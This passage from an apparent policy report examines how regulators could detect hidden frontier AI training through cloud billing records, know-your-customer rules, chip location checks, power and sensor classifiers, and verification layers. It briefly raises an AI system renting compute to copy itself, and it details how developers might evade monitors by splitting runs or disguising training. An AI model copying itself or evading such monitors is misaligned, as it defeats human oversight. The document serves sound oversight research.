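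SB 53 protects some of those engineers. A developer may not punish employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise it internally. But its definition of who is covered is narrow. A programmer who only keeps a secret training run going may fall outside it and would have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law.

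Whistleblowing works best against secrets that many people share. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden project has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 50 people involved, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

With five people it is about 10%. The 2% is invented and colleagues influence one another, but the figure probably does rise with the number of people. This is concerning because developers are handing more of their research to AI agents, and a training run that once needed a large team may come to need only a few people.

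Charnock and colleagues want contracts with embedded evaluators to preserve any whistleblowing rights the evaluators have. They also want the contracts to include whistleblowing exceptions to confidentiality terms and to protect evaluators from retaliation by the developer or their own employer. Worried staff may approach evaluators first, because talking to someone on site takes less courage than writing to EU authorities. But staff who know that an outsider is reading the company's chat channels may discuss their doubts elsewhere.

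## What can cloud providers and compute records show?

A hidden training run still needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, even if nobody ever speaks up about it, and the chips often belong to another company. A cloud company that rents out chips has to know who is using them and for how long so that it can bill its customers.

An auditor can measure a developer's compute much more easily than work out what its code does. Two programs that look quite different may do the same thing. Chip use can be added up regardless of what the chips are running. For example, 20,000 chips supply 480,000 chip-hours in a day. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that large training runs are also detectable because they need buildings and a lot of power, and that governments can restrict who gets advanced chips.

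Auditors can learn little about what computing work was for from the number of chip-hours it used. A chatbot, a climate simulation and a banned training run could all use the same number.

### What a cloud company sees without opening customer data

Heim and colleagues and Ansari describe the information that cloud companies already collect for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. Most of it narrows down what a customer could have done without settling what the customer did:

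| What the provider records | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who is paying | Who controls the paying company, unless the provider checks |
| Type and number of chips | The fastest they could work | How much of that speed the software used |
| Chip-hours | An upper limit on the customer's compute | Whether the customer ran one large job or many small ones |
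| Network layout between chips | Whether the chips could work together on one job | Whether they did |
| Power use | How busy the machines were | Which calculations they were doing |
| Volume of network traffic | How much data moved | What the data contained |

A cloud provider can close a customer's account, but it can't identify one forbidden model among the customer's jobs and shut down only that model. Heim and colleagues say that doing so would require looking at the customer's code or data.

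### The arithmetic of a large training run

Suppose a law applies to any model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. A developer rents chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 at the precision commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume they average 40% of that speed. The run then takes:

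10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

That would take about 3,470 hours, or 145 days, on 20,000 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million, and a cloud company would notice a sale that large.

The provider knows the chip-hours exactly but can only roughly estimate the 40% figure. If the software is less efficient and averages 30%, the same run takes 93 million chip-hours. At 50%, it takes 56 million.

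Even at full speed, these chips need about 28 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a customer that has used fewer cannot have crossed the threshold on that provider's chips. Many chips work about twice as fast at lower precision, which would cut the minimum to 14 million. A provider can therefore rule out nearly all of its customers without asking them anything.

It can also give a warning while a run is still going. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommend a threshold in total operations because providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. Ansari describes their idea of a warning whenever a customer's running total reaches a set fraction of the threshold. In the example, a warning at a quarter of 69 million chip-hours would come on day 36, leaving more than three months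 to find out what the customer was doing.

A flag is only a reason to ask what the chips were used for, because the same 20,000 chips could have been used for 145 days to answer customers' questions rather than to train a model. The provider can probably tell the two apart using technical signals such as power use.

The number of operations is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Reasoning training, which teaches a finished language model to work through problems in steps, probably adds more ability for each extra unit of compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. A model could therefore become much more capable without a large increase in the number of operations.

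A fixed threshold also covers more developers every year. Ansari estimates that the compute used in frontier training doubles about every six months. At that pace, a developer whose runs use a tenth of the threshold will reach it in about 20 months. Egan and Heim want the government to revise the threshold regularly for this reason, and to keep it high enough to exclude developers who are far from the frontier.

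### Four jobs for a cloud company

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues propose that the law should give cloud companies some of the regulator's work. Airlines already do something similar when they check and record passengers' identities and refuse to let some passengers board.

A cloud company would first act as a securer, protecting its customers' model weights and data from theft. It already provides guards, locks, firewalls and controls on who can access each machine. Heim and colleagues judge these measures adequate against opportunistic thieves if the customer also takes precautions, but not against skilled, patient and well-funded attackers.

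A cloud provider acting as a record keeper would store information about who used its chips and how much. This is the easiest job, since companies already do most of it. Much of the information could stay with the company until an official had a legal reason to ask for it. Records also help investigators find out after an accident who was running the system that caused harm.

Verifying takes more effort because the provider has to check what the customer says. Suppose a developer says it used its chips to train several models, all too small to need reporting. The provider would compare this with the pattern of use and refer any mismatch to the regulator. Before supplying enough chips for a very large run, it could also ask for proof that the developer had notified the government. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional spot checks for less risky customers and continuous monitoring for riskier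 ones.

Finally, a provider could act as an enforcer by slowing a customer's work, holding it for review or cutting the customer off. Providers have the technical means to do this to any account within minutes, which is faster than any regulator could act without control of the machines.

It is less clear whether cloud providers would want to police AI developers. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic has contracts for AI chips worth about $800 billion. A supplier with a share of that business has a strong financial incentive to believe its customer's explanations. Some providers are also close partners of the developers they would be policing, or part of the same company. It would probably be safer for cloud companies to keep and report the records, with penalties for omissions, and for a government body to decide when to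 cut off a major developer.

### Knowing who the customer is

Records of chip-hours are much less useful if the provider doesn't know who the customer is. Know-your-customer rules require banks to identify customers before opening an account, and banks must also report certain activity. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the United States should apply similar rules to companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

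Egan and Heim started from a gap in American export controls. Since October 2022 the controls had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals because they thought it would be hard to enforce and would encourage China to rely on its own chips. Renting also gives the government more control than selling does, because a provider can shut off a rented chip at any time, while nobody can recall an exported one.

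Their scheme has the following parts:

1. The government sets a threshold of compute, high enough that only customers working near the frontier reach it.
2. A provider finds out who those customers are, checks for fraud and keeps records.
3. The provider reports any customer that matches a high-risk profile written by the government.
4. The Commerce Department runs the scheme and can require providers to refuse particular customers.
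5. The United States persuades other countries to adopt similar rules.

Ansari's version of the identity check also covers the customer's ultimate owners, its key staff and its stated reason for wanting the compute. A company name alone would be of little use, because anyone can register a new company.

Privacy is a smaller problem here than it was with encrypted messages. The provider reads no code or conversations, and the customers who reach the threshold are companies that spend tens of millions of dollars. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that governments could still misuse the reports, and that a customer may regard its compute use as a trade secret, since a rival could infer from a sudden jump in rented chips that a new model is coming.

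Egan and Heim also suggest in a footnote that the customer could be an AI system looking for machines to copy itself onto. An identity check would make this harder, though a system with a stolen account would pass it.

### When a customer uses several providers

Suppose the developer in the example rents 5,000 chips from each of four cloud companies. Each company bills the developer for about 17 million chip-hours over the 145 days, well below the 28 million needed to reach the threshold even with the chips running at full speed. Each could truthfully tell a regulator that its chips could not have performed 10²⁶ FLOP for this customer. Only someone with all four bills could see that the total was 69 million chip-hours.

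Splitting a single training run this way can slow it down. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a large run needed its chips in one place because slow links between sites would leave them waiting for one another. But in 2026 Ansari counted methods for distributing training among the main threats to rules based on compute. Much of the work that goes into a model is also already divided into separate steps, so a developer can generate training data in one data centre and do the later stages of training in another.

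Developers have ordinary reasons to use more than one cloud provider. Anthropic, for instance, has partnerships with both Amazon and Google. A rule applied to each provider separately would therefore undercount the compute used by honest developers as well as dishonest ones.

Combining the providers' records would solve this, but the providers would have to count in the same units and recognise the same customer under different account names. Heim and colleagues call for standard reports to make this possible. Competitors who exchange information about their customers may worry about antitrust law, and Egan and Heim want the US government to publish guidance on what the law allows. It might be simpler for every provider to report to one government office, which would combine the records. Providers would then learn nothing about their rivals' customers.

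Even a complete national register covers only one country. If a developer rents half its chips from a company in an uncooperative country, the register would show only the other half.

### Reporting rules since 2023

The United States came close to building such a register. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

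The order defined such a cluster as one with a maximum speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 of the chips in the example. The 20,000-chip cluster would not have counted, even though it could train a reportable model in under five months. The government would have learned of that run only if the developer reported it.

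President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a proposed rule requiring the reports every quarter.

The order also dealt with cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. It did not cover American customers, a gap that Heim and colleagues wanted to close. The identity requirement also rested on an order from January 2021, so it did not depend entirely on Biden's. The rule was still a proposal when Biden's order ended, and it appears to have remained one since.

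Ansari sees the 2023 order as evidence that reporting by cloud companies is workable. This seems too generous, because the customer rule was still a draft when the order ended. The order does show that a government can set a threshold and require reports from the companies above it. Nobody found out whether companies with something to hide would have reported accurately.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a model it covered, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which became law a year later, left out those requirements.

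The compute thresholds now in force in the EU and California place duties on developers. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

Governments sometimes require data centres to report figures. Heim and colleagues mention an EU rule that requires any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for only a few hundred AI chips, to report its energy use, its data traffic and the amount of data it stores and processes. The rule's purpose is environmental, and the figures don't identify any customer's work, but it shows that regular reporting is not an unusual burden for data centres.

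### Developers that own their chips

These records are most useful when the cloud provider and the developer are separate companies, because the provider's bills are then evidence that the developer does not control. When a developer owns its data centres, there are no such bills to check.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business. It warns that the compute a developer uses can differ from the compute it owns, since some developers mainly rent. A regulator overseeing several developers would therefore need cloud bills for those that rent, internal records for those that own their compute, and both for those that do some of each.

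Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to both arrangements, so that a company can't avoid them by calling its use "internal". This would close a legal gap but leave the regulator relying on the company's own records. Outside sources such as chip makers' sales records and electricity bills provide some evidence, but neither shows what the chips were used for.

Anthropic has begun to publish some of this voluntarily. Its share-sale filing breaks down the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing reports that most of the money went to research and development, and that less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. These figures are more credible than those in a blog post because a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face large lawsuits. However, the breakdown covers only spending, and "research and development" can include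 safety experiments as well as work on more powerful models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers that category in more detail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives some of the results. Between 13 and 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and research led by AI systems took about 12%. These figures cover only one week, and Anthropic both chose the week and did the measuring. Such figures will be much more useful once the outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to host can monitor them.

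### Dean and Larsen's scheme

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a four-step process for a company to account for everything its chips do and have an outsider check the account. Dean and Larsen call the result a verified compute allocation disclosure. They want it for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI, but a regulator could use the same accounts to check compliance with other rules.

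1. **Log every workload.** The company keeps a database covering all its chip-hours. Each entry says what kind of job it was, who ran it, when, and on which type of chip. For a research job, the entry also identifies the code and datasets, and links to any AI agent that started the job or that the job started. For inference, it names the model, counts the tokens and says whether the answers later went into training.
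2. **Classify and add up.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. AI systems and people then sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capability work. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle because of breakdowns, spare machines or new equipment waiting to start.
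3. **Publish the split.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company releases the percentages, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancy the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
4. **Have it audited.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of an ordinary company that uses 64% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. Another 2% serves customers in conversations that the company then uses for training, so Dean and Larsen count it as capability work, which brings the total for that work to 66%. Filters against misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. After a slowdown, the same company would use 20% of its compute for capability work and 51% to serve customers.

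The published sample in step 3 helps check the sorting in step 2. Dean and Larsen want the company to choose each project with probability proportional to the compute it used. If a tenth of the compute labelled harmless were capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45%. Even when the sample includes such a project, someone still has to recognise it as capability work from its description.

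That may be difficult, because Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of capability work and there are many borderline cases. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, improves both safety and the product. Counting every mixed project as capability work makes the rule stricter, but people will still disagree about what is mixed.

An earlier proposal avoids much of this argument. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that the law could require a company to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, with auditors inside the company to check. The company would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. If it used that share to improve its models, it would pay for the work and its competitors would get the benefit. An auditor would then mostly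 have to check whether the company published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for. However, researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in safety experiments because they would have to reveal them, and the research could become less useful.

The penalties matter as much as the accounts. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial filings or a dedicated law with stronger penalties. They expect a chief executive who could be liable for a false figure to order some checks of their own.

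### What a 6% error allows

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version would be reliable if a company were under real pressure to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then, but this is an estimate for a system nobody has built. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

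An error of 6% would be small enough for the paper's purpose. It could not explain the difference if a company said it had cut capability work from 66% of its compute to 20%. The paper also discusses a cap of 15%, which it roughly estimates would delay a period of very rapid AI-driven progress by a year if it began in January 2027. An error of six percentage points would matter more there, because a company reporting 15% might really be at 21%.

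An error of 6% is large for a rule about a single training run. If a developer has 500,000 chips and the error is a share of all its compute, the unexplained part equals 30,000 chips working full-time. At the speed in the earlier example, those chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 96 days. An auditor could therefore confirm that the company's overall split is accurate to within 6% and still be unable to rule out that the company had trained a model above the legal threshold.

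Some customers have a zero data retention arrangement, which adds to the uncertainty because the company logs the account, the model and the number of tokens but keeps no text. An auditor can confirm that the chips were answering requests. It is much harder to confirm that the work was the customer's own and had nothing to do with the developer's research, and the line between "serving customers" and everything else depends on that distinction. Dean and Larsen treat classifying this compute as a separate problem, which grows with the share of customers who ask for the arrangement.

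The audit also has to cover chips that never appear in the database. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor must check both that the compute it can see follows the split the company reported and that there is no other compute. Lifland argues that nearly any rule on AI development needs the second check, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, if a company has promised to wait some months before its own staff use a new model, the auditor has to know that nobody is running the model on machines outside the accounts.

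Cloud bills can supply part of the answer, and so can sales records from the chip makers.

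## Can physical signals show where AI chips are and what they are doing?

Sales records show who bought an AI chip, but the buyer can ship it elsewhere or use it for a purpose not disclosed to the seller. A working chip takes up space, draws power and gives off heat, and an outsider can measure some of this without reading any data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes checking how known data centres are used from searching for hidden ones or for large, scattered collections of chips.

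### Finding data centres from outside

A cluster large enough for frontier training is hard to hide. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the 20,000 chips in the earlier example would need 28 megawatts, about as much as 23,000 American homes use on average. The site would need a large building, a lot of cooling equipment, and either a strong grid connection or its own generators.

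Satellite photographs can show a data centre being built, and Ansari writes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared one by its heat. The electricity company usually meters the site, and an auditor can convert the energy used into a rough amount of compute. At 28 megawatts, the 145-day run would use about 97 million kilowatt-hours. A site that used half as much in that time could not have completed the run on those chips, but might have on newer, more efficient ones.

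These methods are much better at finding a data centre than at showing what it does, because other heavy computing can draw as much power as AI training. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study measuring how often detection based on power alone raises false alarms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Supplier records help because a few companies make nearly all the most advanced AI chips. A government could build on these records with a chip registry that lists each chip's serial number, owner and location and requires owners to report every sale. Ansari warns that such schemes may not work for long, because they rely on chip production staying concentrated. A new registry would also miss chips that changed hands before it began, and smugglers would file false reports. American export controls already have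 this weakness, because they depend on officials being able to find out where a chip went after its sale but give them no technical means of doing so.

### Timing a chip's replies

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. In the method TechSpot describes, the chip exchanges messages with a distant server over a secure channel, and the server uses how long the messages take to estimate how far away the chip is.

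Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. Each message has to go out and back, so:

distance in km ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server after 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of that server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, so an honest owner with a slow network may fail the test, but a smuggler can't pass it by adding delay. The reply must carry a signature that only that chip can produce. Otherwise, a computer near the server could answer in its place.

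Tim Fist, a former engineer who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, told reporters that this would show which country a chip is in. That is precise enough for export controls, but not for telling apart two data centres in the same city.

Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, now uses a version of this. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software and prove where their chips are. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and relies on server readings and communication delays. Nvidia has sold millions of AI chips, so most are still outside the system.

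The industry had been more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, says that Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Independent experts also told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was available. Nvidia's own requirement largely settles whether tracking is feasible, but not how well the software would resist a determined smuggler, which Nvidia has declined to discuss.

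### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports that senators planned in July to add three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed and that the full text could appear within days. The bills were not yet law in early December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

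The administration has sounded less keen. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)).

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Timed replies are one option, but the department could choose periodic on-site audits instead. An earlier version, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed an American company that controls the chips to certify that none are missing. Rehman objects that audits should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive. This criticism is fair, and the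 paper options are weaker still because they rely on trusting the owner.

The bill has a larger gap for anyone auditing AI developers, because it covers chips that leave the United States, while much of the frontier training that regulators worry about takes place inside the country. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. In November the administration issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced chips (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)), a problem that Egan and Heim raised in 2023. A chip in Singapore can pass every location check while a customer in another country uses it, so enforcing those rules still depends on cloud companies knowing their customers.

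### When a run is spread over many sites

Decentralised training divides one run among several smaller sites, using methods that let the chips exchange their adjustments less often. If a developer split the 20,000 chips among 40 sites, each would have 500 chips and draw 0.7 megawatts, roughly as much as a large office building. This affects some ways of finding chips much more than others:

| Method | What it shows | With 40 small sites |
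|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings, construction and heat | Each site looks like an ordinary commercial building |
| Electricity records | How much power a site uses, and when | No single site stands out, so someone has to connect the bills |
| Chip makers' sales records | Who first bought the chips | The total is unchanged, but buyers can use many company names |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | It still lists every chip whose owner reports honestly |
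| Timed replies | Roughly where each chip is | They work as before on any chip that answers |

A government worried about decentralised training should therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for large buildings. Low reporting thresholds help too, and each of these sites could well be large enough to fall under the EU's environmental reporting rule.

### Why training looks different to a power meter

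Once an auditor has found the chips, the next task is to work out what they are doing. The common estimate of training compute, 6 × weights × tokens, contains a useful clue. About two of the six operations belong to the forward pass, in which the model processes a token and makes a prediction. The other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Inference needs only the forward pass:

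inference ≈ 2 × weights × tokens

Training therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that a developer can spread this energy over a longer period or train less, but can't train the model without the backward pass.

A chip that serves three times as many tokens may use just as much energy, so a power meter can't be used to count tokens. Simple measurements of how hard a chip works also aren't enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari compared the amount of calculation with the amount of data moving through memory, and found that 101 of 286 non-training configurations fell within the training range.

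The pattern over time is more distinctive. A training cycle consists of the forward and backward passes, followed by an optimizer update that changes the weights. The chips probably spend much of the update waiting for memory, so their power draw briefly drops before the cycle starts again. When many chips train together, they also exchange data at regular points in the cycle.

### Reading the chip's own sensors

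Nvidia's chips report signals such as temperature, power draw and memory use. In a June 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these signals once a second. Reading them doesn't slow the chip or directly reveal anything about a customer's code, data or weights.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other jobs such as simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

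The classifier was 98.2% accurate at separating training from everything else, using 30 seconds of readings at a time. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest as training. It was also at least 99% accurate on undisguised work from a chip model it had not been trained on, so a regulator might not need to build a new classifier for every new chip.

A developer hiding a training run would try to make it look like another job. Ansari wrote in April that nobody had systematically tested such disguises, and Rahman and Tajdari then did so over five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises, tried them on the classifier, and retrained it on the results. The first version, trained only on undisguised work, missed one of the disguises every time it was used. Once a classifier had been trained on a disguise, it caught every later use of it.

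The more realistic test is to use disguises the classifier has not seen. Its mean accuracy on these was 95.2%, excluding the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari built by studying an earlier version of the classifier. Those were the hardest, and it detected 43 to 87% of the training hidden by them. A regulator would therefore have good reason to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

### Clamping a probe to the power cable

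In September, Gargiulo and Kulp tried a sensor that an auditor could own (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). They clamped a probe around the wires supplying power to a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the magnetic field from the current about 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time.

The study used 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. The classifier labelled each recording as training, inference or non-AI work, and was 97% accurate on models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update.

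Another 680 recordings covered four ways of disguising training. Even when the classifier had seen no examples of the disguise being tested, it detected at least 99% of the training under three of them. The fourth mixed small, limited updates into a large amount of inference, and the detection rate fell to 48–88%. Gargiulo and Kulp raised the rate to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during an update. They set the rule's threshold so that it raised no new false alarms on the ordinary recordings, so the lack of new false alarms there is weak evidence of how often the rule would raise them elsewhere.

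The faster probe may be better, but comparing this result with the 43% at the bottom of Rahman and Tajdari's range doesn't establish that. Their hardest disguises exploited weaknesses in a particular classifier, which made their test tougher.

Disguises also slow training considerably. Gargiulo and Kulp report the loss of speed for four models, and it ranged from 28% to 69%. At those rates, a 145-day run would take about 200 to 470 days unless the developer used more chips, which would be harder to hide. The disguise that worked best changes only a small part of the model, so it would be a poor way to build a new frontier model, though it might be enough to change how an existing one behaves. These detection methods therefore look more useful against a secret frontier run than against a small amount of illicit fine-tuning.

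### Who controls the meter

Whether the chip's own readings can be trusted depends on who might be cheating. A cloud customer controls its own programs but not the machine they run on, so the cloud company can collect the readings itself. This would help with the customer who splits a run among four providers, because each provider could at least report that its share of the chips was being used for training.

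A developer that owns its data centre controls the software that collects the readings. It could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job while the chips do something else, and a better classifier would not help against false data. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold in this case only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering, which requires changes to the chip or its built-in software.

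An external power meter avoids much of this problem and can also measure power use that the chip's sensors miss. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one desktop computer into such a meter for 49 of their workloads. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the parts other than the AI chip drew 68–80 watts. Under some disguises they drew 180–230 watts, because the disguise kept the main processor busy.

The auditor then has to protect the meter. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a probe would require physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. The auditor would need to know that nobody had moved the probe and that the chip had no second power supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists sensor design, tamper-proof server enclosures and predicting how much power a declared job should use among the problems that still need research.

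A probe that takes many readings per second could also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's design and weights from physical signals. Their classifier was still 94.6% accurate with 256 times fewer readings per second, so a regulator could accept a slower probe, although it might still leak some information.

### From one chip to 100,000

Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight at once. A frontier developer may have 100,000 or more, running thousands of jobs that start, crash and move between machines. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several chips at a time, and they expect larger runs to stay recognisable because the chips have to communicate so much. This is plausible, but tests on eight chips don't prove it.

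The inference in both studies was also simpler than in a commercial service. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the models only processed input text, whereas a chatbot spends much of its time generating text. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a service with many simultaneous users.

False alarms, which swamped the search for rare topics in chatbot traffic, could be a nuisance here too. Imagine a data centre with 100,000 chips that does nothing but answer customers. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,060 chips in any 30-second period. Over a day that comes to:

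100,000 × 2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 8.8 million false flags

A regulator could ignore brief flags and look for thousands of connected chips that seem to be training for days. That would remove random errors, but it wouldn't help with an inference service whose normal pattern of activity resembles training, because the classifier would keep misidentifying it.

The auditor could also check a random sample of the chips. If a hidden run used 5,000 of the 100,000 chips, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Even a detector that caught only 48% of the disguised chips would have about a 91% chance of correctly flagging at least one. At a 3% false-alarm rate, the sample would also produce about three false flags to investigate. This calculation assumes that the developer can't tell which chips the auditor has picked and move the hidden work to others.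 That would be difficult to ensure if somebody has to clamp the probe on by hand.

### Training is usually legal

AI developers train models all the time, so detecting training at a developer's main research cluster gives a regulator very little information. Detecting it would be much more informative at a site that the developer had declared for inference only, or during an agreed halt to training.

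Most current rules depend on facts that a power meter can't record. Under a compute threshold, the regulator needs to know whether 69 million chip-hours of training went into one model or fifty small ones. If the law requires safety tests, the meter can't show whether the developer ran them. For deployed models, it may show that the chips are doing inference, but not which model is running or whether its filters are on.

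The line between training and inference is also less clear than the two studies suggest. In reasoning training, a model typically generates many practice answers before the developer uses them to adjust its weights. The chips generating those answers are doing inference and would probably look like it to a sensor, although their work is part of a training run. Dean and Larsen's accounts would record that the answers were used for training, but a sensor can't detect how they are used.

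A regulator could still use the signals to decide when to start asking questions. If thousands of linked chips appeared to have been training for three months and the developer had not notified the European Commission of a new model, the Commission would have good grounds to demand the training records.

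## Can a developer prove compliance without revealing its secrets?

Training records contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets, including its code, its data and snapshots of its weights. A company may show them to a regulator that can fine it for refusing, but a government is much less likely to show them to a rival government, even if both have agreed to limit the AI they build. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a claim about computing work without giving the checker the data behind it.

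### Four things to check and six ways to check them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025, sets out what such a check has to establish. It uses the word "prover" for the party that must show it follows a rule, and "verifier" for the party that checks. The prover can be a government or a company, and in the examples below it is an AI developer. The developer first declares its large computing jobs in confidence. The verifier then has to confirm that:

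1. the developer did the work it declared, in the way it declared;
2. that work follows the rules;
3. the developer's known data centres did no other large jobs;
4. the developer has no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

A dishonest developer needs only one gap, so a verification scheme is about as good as its weakest part. If a verifier has a 99% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the developer will hide a data centre.

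The paper describes six "layers" of verification. A complete version of any one layer would cover all four points, and using several would protect against the failure of one.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of their own work | Chips have security flaws, and the verifier may not trust their maker |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data that chips exchange | The strongest version needs new hardware next to the chips |
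| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted chips repeat some of the declared work | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for evidence | Other countries can't easily check what the agencies find |

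Governments could fairly soon start using the layers that rely on people. According to the paper, a determined cheat could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

The same month, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but might be able to within a few years if they made a serious effort. The researchers were much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which armies want to keep secret.

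### Fixing the record in advance

Most of the technical methods use a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same one. A developer can therefore commit itself to a record without showing it:

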